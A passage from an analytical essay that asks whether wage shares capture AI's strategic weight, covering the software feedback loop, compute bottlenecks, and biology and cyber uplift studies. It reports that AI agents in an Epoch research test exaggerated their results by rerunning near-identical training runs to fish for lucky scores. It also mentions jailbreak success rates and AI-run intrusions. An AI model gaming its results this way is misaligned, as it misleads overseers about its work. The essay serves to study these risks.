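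Whether a field is a bottleneck or supplementary doesn't depend on its current wages. Restaurants and hotels could be supplementary even if they employ millions of people, and a field with 0.05% of wages could be a bottleneck.

Restrepo's main result is that once AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, but may leave some supplementary work to people forever. AI could do that work too, but the computing power it would need could produce more elsewhere.

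Definitions that require all work therefore depend heavily on what "can do" means. If it means AI could do the work given enough computing power, a supplementary task such as running a hotel could delay the date at which the definition is met. If it means employers would choose AI for every job, AGI might never arrive, since some people would always be cheaper than the computing power needed to replace them. Todd's reading of OpenAI's charter, in which an employer would prefer the AI for nearly any job, carries some of the same risk.

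Defining AGI strictly, as AI that can do every task, also turns a disagreement about AI's effects into one about when AGI will arrive. Cunningham notes that several economists expect AI to have modest effects because bottlenecks will remain. Under the strict definition, a remaining bottleneck only shows that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

One could instead define AGI as AI that can do all bottleneck work, meaning the work that economic growth needs. Unautomated hotel work would then no longer delay the date of AGI, and science would count for more than its small wage share. But Restrepo admits that the boundary of bottleneck work depends on future tastes and technology, so nobody could draw it with confidence today. The definition would also leave out dangerous work that growth doesn't need, such as making pathogens more contagious.

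Wages would be an even worse guide after AGI than before it. In Restrepo's model, labor's share of GDP falls toward zero, and people who do bottleneck work end up earning only what it would cost to run the computers that could replace them. A doctor's pay, for example, would depend on how much computing power it takes to do a doctor's work.

### Where a wage share remains useful

Hulten's theorem was built for modest improvements in work that people already do, and it works well for them. If a new tool makes accountants 5% faster, their wage bill gives a good estimate of what the improvement is worth this year. Anthropic's more cautious figure, which accounts for how often Claude fails at a task, is an extra 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year. A sustained extra point would return US productivity growth to its rate in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which is useful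 to know when setting interest rates or planning a budget.

Wage shares also show where AI companies can expect to find customers and whose income is at risk. A tenth of what registered nurses earn is about $34 billion a year, six times the combined pay of all computer research scientists in the country. A government deciding where to spend retraining money should therefore worry far more about AI that can do a tenth of a nurse's job than about AI that can do all of a computer research scientist's.

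## AI research that speeds up AI research

An AI system that can do an AI researcher's job can help build a better system, which can then do more research on the same chips. This is called the software feedback loop. Automating a nurse's job doesn't create one, because treating patients doesn't improve the system. The loop is the main reason to think that AI research drives takeoff, which is the objection's second premise, and a researcher's wages don't reflect the loop's effect.

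The loop might still have very little effect. Each improvement makes AI researchers more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement is harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### The feedback equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do when running it. Let R be research effort. A standard assumption in growth economics is that

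growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant that sets the starting pace, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The real value is probably lower, because people working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Restrepo's model of science has the same form and uses β in the same way, with λ set to 1.

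When people do the research, R doesn't depend on A. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. To keep the growth rate constant, the workforce must grow so that R^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort therefore supports λ/β doublings of A.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

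growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates as the software improves if λ/β is above 1, which makes the exponent positive, and fades if λ/β is below 1, which makes it negative. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one. The table applies this formula to four values of λ/β, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| Months needed for | λ/β = 2 | λ/β = 1.2 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 0.8 |
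|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 4.2 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 3rd doubling | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 4th doubling | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| 5th doubling | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 10th doubling | 0.3 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 28.5 |
| **All ten doublings** | **19.8** | **37.7** | **60.0** | **147.7** |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. That takes a little over three years if λ/β is 1.2 and more than twelve years if it is 0.8.

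When λ/β is above 1, the equation eventually makes A infinite. At 1.2, for example, this happens after 55 months. There must be some limit to how much work a chip can do, so the equation can describe a period of rapid progress but not how it ends.

The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly it accelerates. If λ were 0.5 and the ratio were still 1.2, the ten doublings would take 47 months instead of 38.

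A fading loop can still produce a lot of progress if it starts with a large jump in research effort. Suppose that software has been doubling every six months, and then automation makes research effort ten times as large. With λ at 1 and λ/β at 0.8, progress is ten times as fast at first and then slows. It returns to its old pace after about 31 months, when the software is 10,000 times better. At the old pace, the same improvement would have taken 80 months. People who debate whether λ/β is above or below 1 may therefore be giving that threshold too much importance. But this example assumes that research needs only researchers, which is probably false.

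### What λ/β might be

One can estimate λ/β by comparing how many times some kind of software has doubled in efficiency with how many times the research effort behind it has doubled. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, published estimates for several kinds of software. These included about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, where the loop would fade, and about 1.4 for computer vision, where it would accelerate.

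Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett summarize this work in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They say that if research effort were the only input, runaway software progress with chips held fixed would be "about as likely as not".

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 analysis, with 1.2 in the middle. If we spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, about 58% of it lies above 1, which is close to Epoch's verdict. The range is so wide that, with λ at 1, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last at the bottom of the range and about 40% less time at the top.

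More data would only partly narrow the range, because research effort and software efficiency have both risen fairly smoothly and many combinations of λ and β fit the same history. As with wage shares, it is also unclear whose effort to count. Stockfish has a well-defined group of contributors, but ideas used in language models come from universities, chip designers and rival companies.

Another problem is that most of the historical data on AI measure training efficiency, meaning how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard, while A in the equation is the amount of research that a fixed set of chips can do. A company that learns to train models with less computing power may use what it saves to train a smarter model instead of running more copies of the old one, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. If a small gain in intelligence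 is worth many extra researchers, the true ratio is higher than the historical estimates suggest.

Another problem probably makes the estimates too high. Past researchers had a growing number of chips, and these calculations treat progress that came partly from the chips as the work of researchers alone.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Among the kinds of software Epoch studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Erdil and Barnett take this as a sign that experiments matter, though it doesn't show how well extra researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments.

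They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 as an example, which is Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. To see what it would mean for AI research, we can put researchers (R) and computing power for experiments (C) into the CES function from the discussion of wage shares. Each starts at 1 with an equal share. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.7, or about −0.43, and its inverse is about −2.33:

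research output = (0.5 × R^(−0.43) + 0.5 × C^(−0.43))^(−2.33)

Hold C at 1 and let R grow without limit. R^(−0.43) shrinks toward zero, so only the second term inside the brackets remains:

research output = 0.5^(−2.33) = 2^2.33 ≈ 5.0

An unlimited number of free researchers would therefore raise research output only about fivefold, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The next table shows how much this result depends on the elasticity.

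| Number of researchers | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.9 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.33× | 1.38× | 1.40× | 1.41× |
| Rises 10-fold | 1.8× | 2.4× | 2.9× | 3.2× |
| Rises 100-fold | 2.0× | 3.7× | 7.5× | 10× |
| No limit | 2.0× | 5.0× | 512× | No limit |

Doubling the number of researchers produces almost the same gain under all four elasticities, so data from a period when companies doubled their staff would reveal little about what a million AI researchers could do. The maximum gain also depends heavily on the starting shares. With an elasticity of 0.7, the maximum gain is about 25-fold if computing power's starting share is one quarter, but only twofold if that share is three quarters.

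Research output now replaces R in the feedback equation. Since researchers start with half the weight, doubling their number initially helps only as much as it would if λ were half as large, and the benefit shrinks further as they multiply. Growth accelerates only while λ times the researchers' current share is greater than β. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.25, a ratio of 4, which is above Forethought's range. Growth would still stop accelerating once the software was 13 times better, and growth would then be only 36% faster than at the start. With a ratio of 1.2, growth would never accelerate. Erdil and Barnett similarly conclude that with an elasticity of 0.7, the loop would fizzle out before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

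The bottleneck also limits what a sudden jump in effort can do. If automation raised research output fivefold, the maximum, progress would at first be five times as fast. With λ at 1 and a ratio of 1.2, it would return to its old pace once the software was about seven times better. At the ordinary rate of three- to fourfold a year, a sevenfold improvement takes roughly a year and a half. A company that achieved it in a few months would have a valuable lead, but the gain would be far short of a thousandfold improvement.

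If the bottleneck is this tight, AI research has too little strategic weight to support the second premise, but that weight is still far greater than its 0.05% share of wages.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

One reply is that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. A factory worker without a machine can do almost nothing, but a researcher without chips can reread old results, work out the mathematics of a method or design a better experiment. Tom Davidson made this kind of argument for Forethought in 2025. Economists have also estimated their elasticities from modest changes in the ratio of labor to capital, and the software feedback loop would change that ratio enormously.

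Erdil and Barnett concede that they know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research and can't rule out a value of 1 or more. They still consider runaway progress unlikely by default, because inputs in other parts of the economy tend to be hard to substitute for one another. They also point out that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have already automated much research work without an explosion of discoveries.

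That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it only shows that automating some research tasks does little while people still have to do the others. If AI could do every research task, only the limit on experiments would remain. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the record isn't direct evidence of how well researchers can substitute for experiments.

A better reply, in my judgment of the mathematics alone, would be hard to find than the one about savings in computing power.

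Better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the same kind. Suppose the software becomes 100 times better and the number of AI researchers rises 100-fold with it. With an elasticity of 0.7, research output rises 3.7-fold if each experiment needs as much computing power as before, 24-fold if it needs a tenth as much, and 100-fold if it needs a hundredth as much, at which point computing power is no longer a bottleneck.

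Good judgment saves computing power as well. A researcher who spots a bug before a training run starts, or stops a hopeless run early, gets more from the same chips.

How far these savings go depends on how well small experiments predict results on large models. Some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, so researchers have to test them at close to full size. If the largest models keep growing, the tests grow too and use up the savings. Assuming full savings is therefore probably too optimistic, but assuming none, as the fivefold limit does, is too pessimistic.

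### How much research AI agents do at OpenAI

The loop fully starts only when AI can replace researchers, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how close they are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent running time for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices.

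If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, research effort would be 4.1 times its former level. With λ at 1, progress would be 4.1 times as fast if researchers were the only input, and 1.8 times as fast with equal shares and an elasticity of 0.7. OpenAI does not report a speed-up of either size. It finds that its researchers run more experiments than before, but notes that its computing power has also grown, and it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures of activity.

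An agent's hour is worth less than a person's for some kinds of work. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced. By November, agents could complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

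This unevenness limits the speed-up. If AI did three quarters of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish only four times as fast. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated how far AI automates each one. These ratings should make it easier to see which tasks are delaying the rest.

The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model called Luna from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training turns a model trained on large amounts of text into a useful assistant. Using one model to improve a smaller one is part of the feedback loop, but the loop will continue only if models also improve their successors.

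### Whether agents can have the ideas

AI agents are already good at tasks where the goal is to raise or lower a number. In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. Build Fast with AI (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between a common starting point and a record that dozens of people had taken months to reach.

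The same model did far worse when it had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that asked agents for a new post-training technique. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

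On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time. Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This counts against the argument that AI researchers would save computing power, because these agents wasted it and people then had to check everything the agents had written.

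Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, appeared to have memorized details of SDPO from their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but neither model matched the original. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as thinking of one.

The test covers a single invention and compares the models with a published success. That is a demanding standard, because many human researchers who try to improve post-training also fail. The result shows that these models couldn't reliably do this kind of research alone, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

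In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished submissions to the machine learning conference NeurIPS, then asked the original authors to grade the papers it wrote. They chose this method to avoid relying on ordinary peer review, which is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

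For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, additional credit for experiments, and full web access. It did all the engineering without human help. But the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agent chose research directions much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. It asked other AI systems to review its drafts dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. It finished both projects with more than half of its model credit unspent, so poor judgment about how to use its resources limited it more than a shortage of them.

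The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. There were also only two projects. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result is less likely to be due to the choice of model or software.

The two experiments show that in mid-2026 agents could not yet take over whole research projects, so research effort was not rising in proportion to A, as the full loop requires. This is evidence that the loop had not started, but it is hardly any evidence against the second premise, which is about how powerful the loop would be once that condition held. Neither experiment measures λ/β or the elasticity of substitution.

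Results like these may also go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Google's report and its chief's remarks

If this feedback loop were already powerful, AI progress should be speeding up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people stayed involved.

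Six weeks later, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu seemed to take a different view. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. But Faisal (2026) pointed out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

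The situation may have changed in those six weeks, but the two statements are also compatible. When β is above zero, research effort has to keep growing just to hold progress steady. AI could be supplying much of that growth, which would make it a major factor in Google's progress without making progress any faster. The number of releases isn't enough to tell whether progress has sped up, since a company can release several versions of similar technology in quick succession.

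The safety report is the better evidence of the two because it directly addresses the overall pace of research. It counts against a strong loop at Google in October 2026. Like the experiments with agents, it doesn't show what would happen if people were no longer needed. Evidence from other companies is harder to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for instance, left large uncertainties, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

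Public test scores don't yet show a clear acceleration either. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, on which the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above what the earlier trend would have predicted, and that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. A score above the trend could therefore come from more chips, better software, or both. Accelerating gains in software efficiency would be clearer evidence of the software feedback loop if the computing power available for experiments grew at a constant rate.

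## Biological and cyber harm that wages do not record

Biology and cyber offense could have large strategic weight even without the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI. An AI system may raise the chance of a disaster merely by helping more people do what a few specialists can already do. The specialists' pay does not reflect this harm because, as with other externalities, most of it would fall on others.

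### A model of expected harm

For a given kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

expected harm = N × p × D

N is the number of people able to carry out the attack, p is the chance that any one of them tries and succeeds that year, and D is the damage a successful attack would do.

The invented pandemic from the discussion of wage shares had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 trillion. This example assumes that the chance comes from 10,000 people who could cause it on purpose, each with a 1 in 10 million chance per year of trying and succeeding. The table shows what happens if an AI system gives more people the ability. Only the last column, the yearly pay of US microbiologists, contains real figures.

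| People able (N) | Chance of an attack each year | Expected harm per year | Microbiologists' wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 100,000 | 1% | $100 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 1,000,000 | About 10% | $1 trillion | $1.8 billion |

The last column stays the same because learning to do a job doesn't create a job. If the 90,000 newcomers in the second row each paid $20 a month for AI, they would add $21.6 million a year to AI companies' revenue and $90 billion to expected harm. The wage-weighted score would be no higher for a system that also taught amateurs a microbiologist's skills.

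Hardly anyone wants to start a pandemic, which is why p is so small in the example. But ten times as many able people still means ten times the expected harm, as long as the newcomers are as dangerous as the people who were already able. They may be less dangerous, because someone determined to kill on that scale could have spent years studying biology, and those who still lack the skill are probably less persistent. But years of training also give people a career to lose and colleagues who might notice that something is wrong, so newcomers without that training could be more dangerous. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. If each newcomer had only a tenth of the original chance, going from 10,000 to 100,000 people would raise expected harm from $10 billion to $19 billion instead of $100 billion.

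The line between able and unable is also less sharp than N implies. A more realistic model splits p into the chance that someone tries and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than without it, raises the chance of success. Researchers can estimate uplift by giving people harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, but they can't run an experiment on how often people attempt the dangerous ones.

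### Why a few skilled people matter more than the profession's size

The output of most work grows with the number of people doing it. A hospital needs roughly twice as many nurses to treat twice as many patients. But a contagious pathogen copies itself, so the damage it does depends very little on how many people worked on it. Doubling the number of medical scientists in the US would not change the risk much if none of the new ones wanted to hurt anyone, while a single capable person who did would increase it far more.

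*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighboring fields may also use AI to fill gaps in what they know.

To see why this could matter, suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 experts each have a 10% chance of success if they try, that a million novices each have a 0.01% chance, and that people in both groups are equally likely to try. The experts then account for ten times as much risk as the novices. An AI system that doubled the experts' chance of success would add as much risk as one that made novices eleven times as likely to succeed.

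The few known cases of worrying use involve trained people. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research with potentially dangerous applications (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Five cases at one company are consistent with the view that intent to cause harm is rare, though a company can only report the cases it notices. The scientists also may not have intended any harm.

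Forecasters also seem to think that novices account for only part of the danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in the laboratory with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. If the uplift applied only to novices and the rest of the risk stayed the same, those figures would imply that novices made up a quarter of the original risk. That is a guess about how the forecasters reasoned, and their answers are opinions, but such an estimate is one of the few available links between a laboratory result and expected harm.

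### From virology questions to laboratory work

Concern about AI and biology grew in 2025 with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. In an essay for METR (2026), a researcher who worked on a later laboratory trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. o3 is old by the standards of late 2026, and its score didn't show whether someone with no laboratory experience could use such advice.

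Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Some used the leading models of mid-2025 and others had only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests with expert scores.

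Scores can still be low after a fourfold improvement. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts them at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, which would mean that the novices still got most answers wrong. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' advice. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

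The largest laboratory trial gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers used models without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

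| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption for the three core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| **Completed the three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

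Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about AI's effect on that outcome. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models than against a modest one. It excluded buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

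If we apply the 1.4-fold estimate in the earlier model only to novices, who make up a quarter of the risk by the forecasters' implied split, the total risk rises by about 10%. A fourfold uplift would raise it by 75%. These figures are illustrative because nobody knows the true split, but they show that biology's strategic weight depends heavily on whether the laboratory result or the computer result is the better guide.

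### How much hands-on skill protects us

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. A model can explain how to handle cells but can't do the physical work. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it. Participants who used AI more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells.

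Suppose novices complete the planning stage of an attempt half the time, but complete the laboratory stage, which is the barrier, only 1% of the time. Their overall chance of success is 0.5%. Perfect planning advice from a model could raise that only to 1%, while help that made the laboratory stage ten times as likely to succeed would raise it to 5%.

Hands-on skill may have been a weaker barrier in the trial than it first appeared. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the AI group's notebooks and chat records for one of the core tasks, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis had implied that 56 people chose the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested poor manual skill. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made choices that could have worked, so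 the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%.

Choosing the materials was a purely computational step, and the models had often given wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect a new trial to show more uplift. That seems likely, but the 41% probably overstates how easy the manual work is, because people who spot bad advice may also be more careful at the bench.

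Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defense, since the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected beginners to find hard. But few people in either group finished the whole sequence, and a real project would also require joining the steps together. The barrier is probably real and shrinking, but no trial of late-2026 models has shown how fast.

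In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little scientific education to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in a controlled setting, with or without a model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some of the instructions reached expert level, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. This is evidence against the tested model giving a large uplift in planning biological attacks, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

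The measured risk also depends on what a new model is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological attack with either a new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The difference was not statistically significant. This comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether its own release adds danger. But if ten releases each raised a novice's chance of success by 20% over the last, the total increase would be about sixfold, and a small trial of each release would probably miss each increase.

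### Why cyberattacks scale by copying

Once someone has written a program that breaks into one company, they can use it on a second with almost no extra effort. It will probably work again if both companies run the same software with the same flaw. Defensive work is harder to spread this way because somebody has to look after each organization's network, and most paid security jobs consist of that work.

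AI makes the attackers' labor copyable too. A gang that wanted to attack more companies at once used to need more skilled people, and it may soon need only more copies of a model. For cyber offense it therefore helps to count attempts separately:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 attackers each make 100 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. Expected harm is $1 billion a year. If AI lets the same 1,000 people make 10,000 attempts each, expected harm rises to $100 billion. This increase requires no new attackers, so the fact that few people intend harm is less reassuring for cyberattacks than for biology.

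Whether this can happen depends on how much of an attack AI can carry out alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that AI models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it calculated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed attacks on both of the institute's simulated company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other.

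METR's figures for ordinary software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. This weakens the objection to economic definitions, which assumes that ability in the three fields can diverge from ability elsewhere. Software developers earn 2.3% of US wages, so an economic score would reflect some of the underlying improvement, though it would not measure the danger.

Dangerous ability also spreads when companies publish models that anyone can download. A company can monitor people who use a model through its website, but it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In 2025 AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at cyber tasks. In 2026 it found that the gap had narrowed, with DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to a leading model released five months earlier. AISI cautions that downloadable models may take longer to match the sudden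 jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical roughly means that a model can break into many well-protected systems without human help. It is the level above "High", where OpenAI had placed its earlier models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

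Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke through the defenses of a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

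OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the public release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to approved users. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and blocks some requests that the model would accept, so the true figure should be lower.

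AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later, independent government test in which both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network, Zero Energy, had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The model's quickest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, which is what a US information security analyst earns in roughly 47 minutes.

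### From test scores to attacks

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards turned off. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company may detect an intruder within the first hour and shut it out. At $50 each, a thousand such attacks would cost less than half of an analyst's salary, but only if a thousand real networks were as undefended as the simulated one.

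Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews skeptics' argument that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. The argument rests partly on GPT-5.5 scoring about as well on a range of cyber tests. The similar scores are evidence that Mythos Preview was not uniquely dangerous, but they don't show that either model was safe. They also suggest that comparable cyber capabilities had already spread to a second company.

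AI has also broken into defended systems outside tests. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three cases: a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 and that AI ran almost entirely; a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026; and attacks on several government bodies in an Asian country that August, reportedly by Chinese actors. Booz Allen is a consultancy with an interest in selling cyber services, and its examples don't fully support its claim that autonomous cyber warfare has arrived. None of them caused anything close to the mass casualties that people usually mean by catastrophe.

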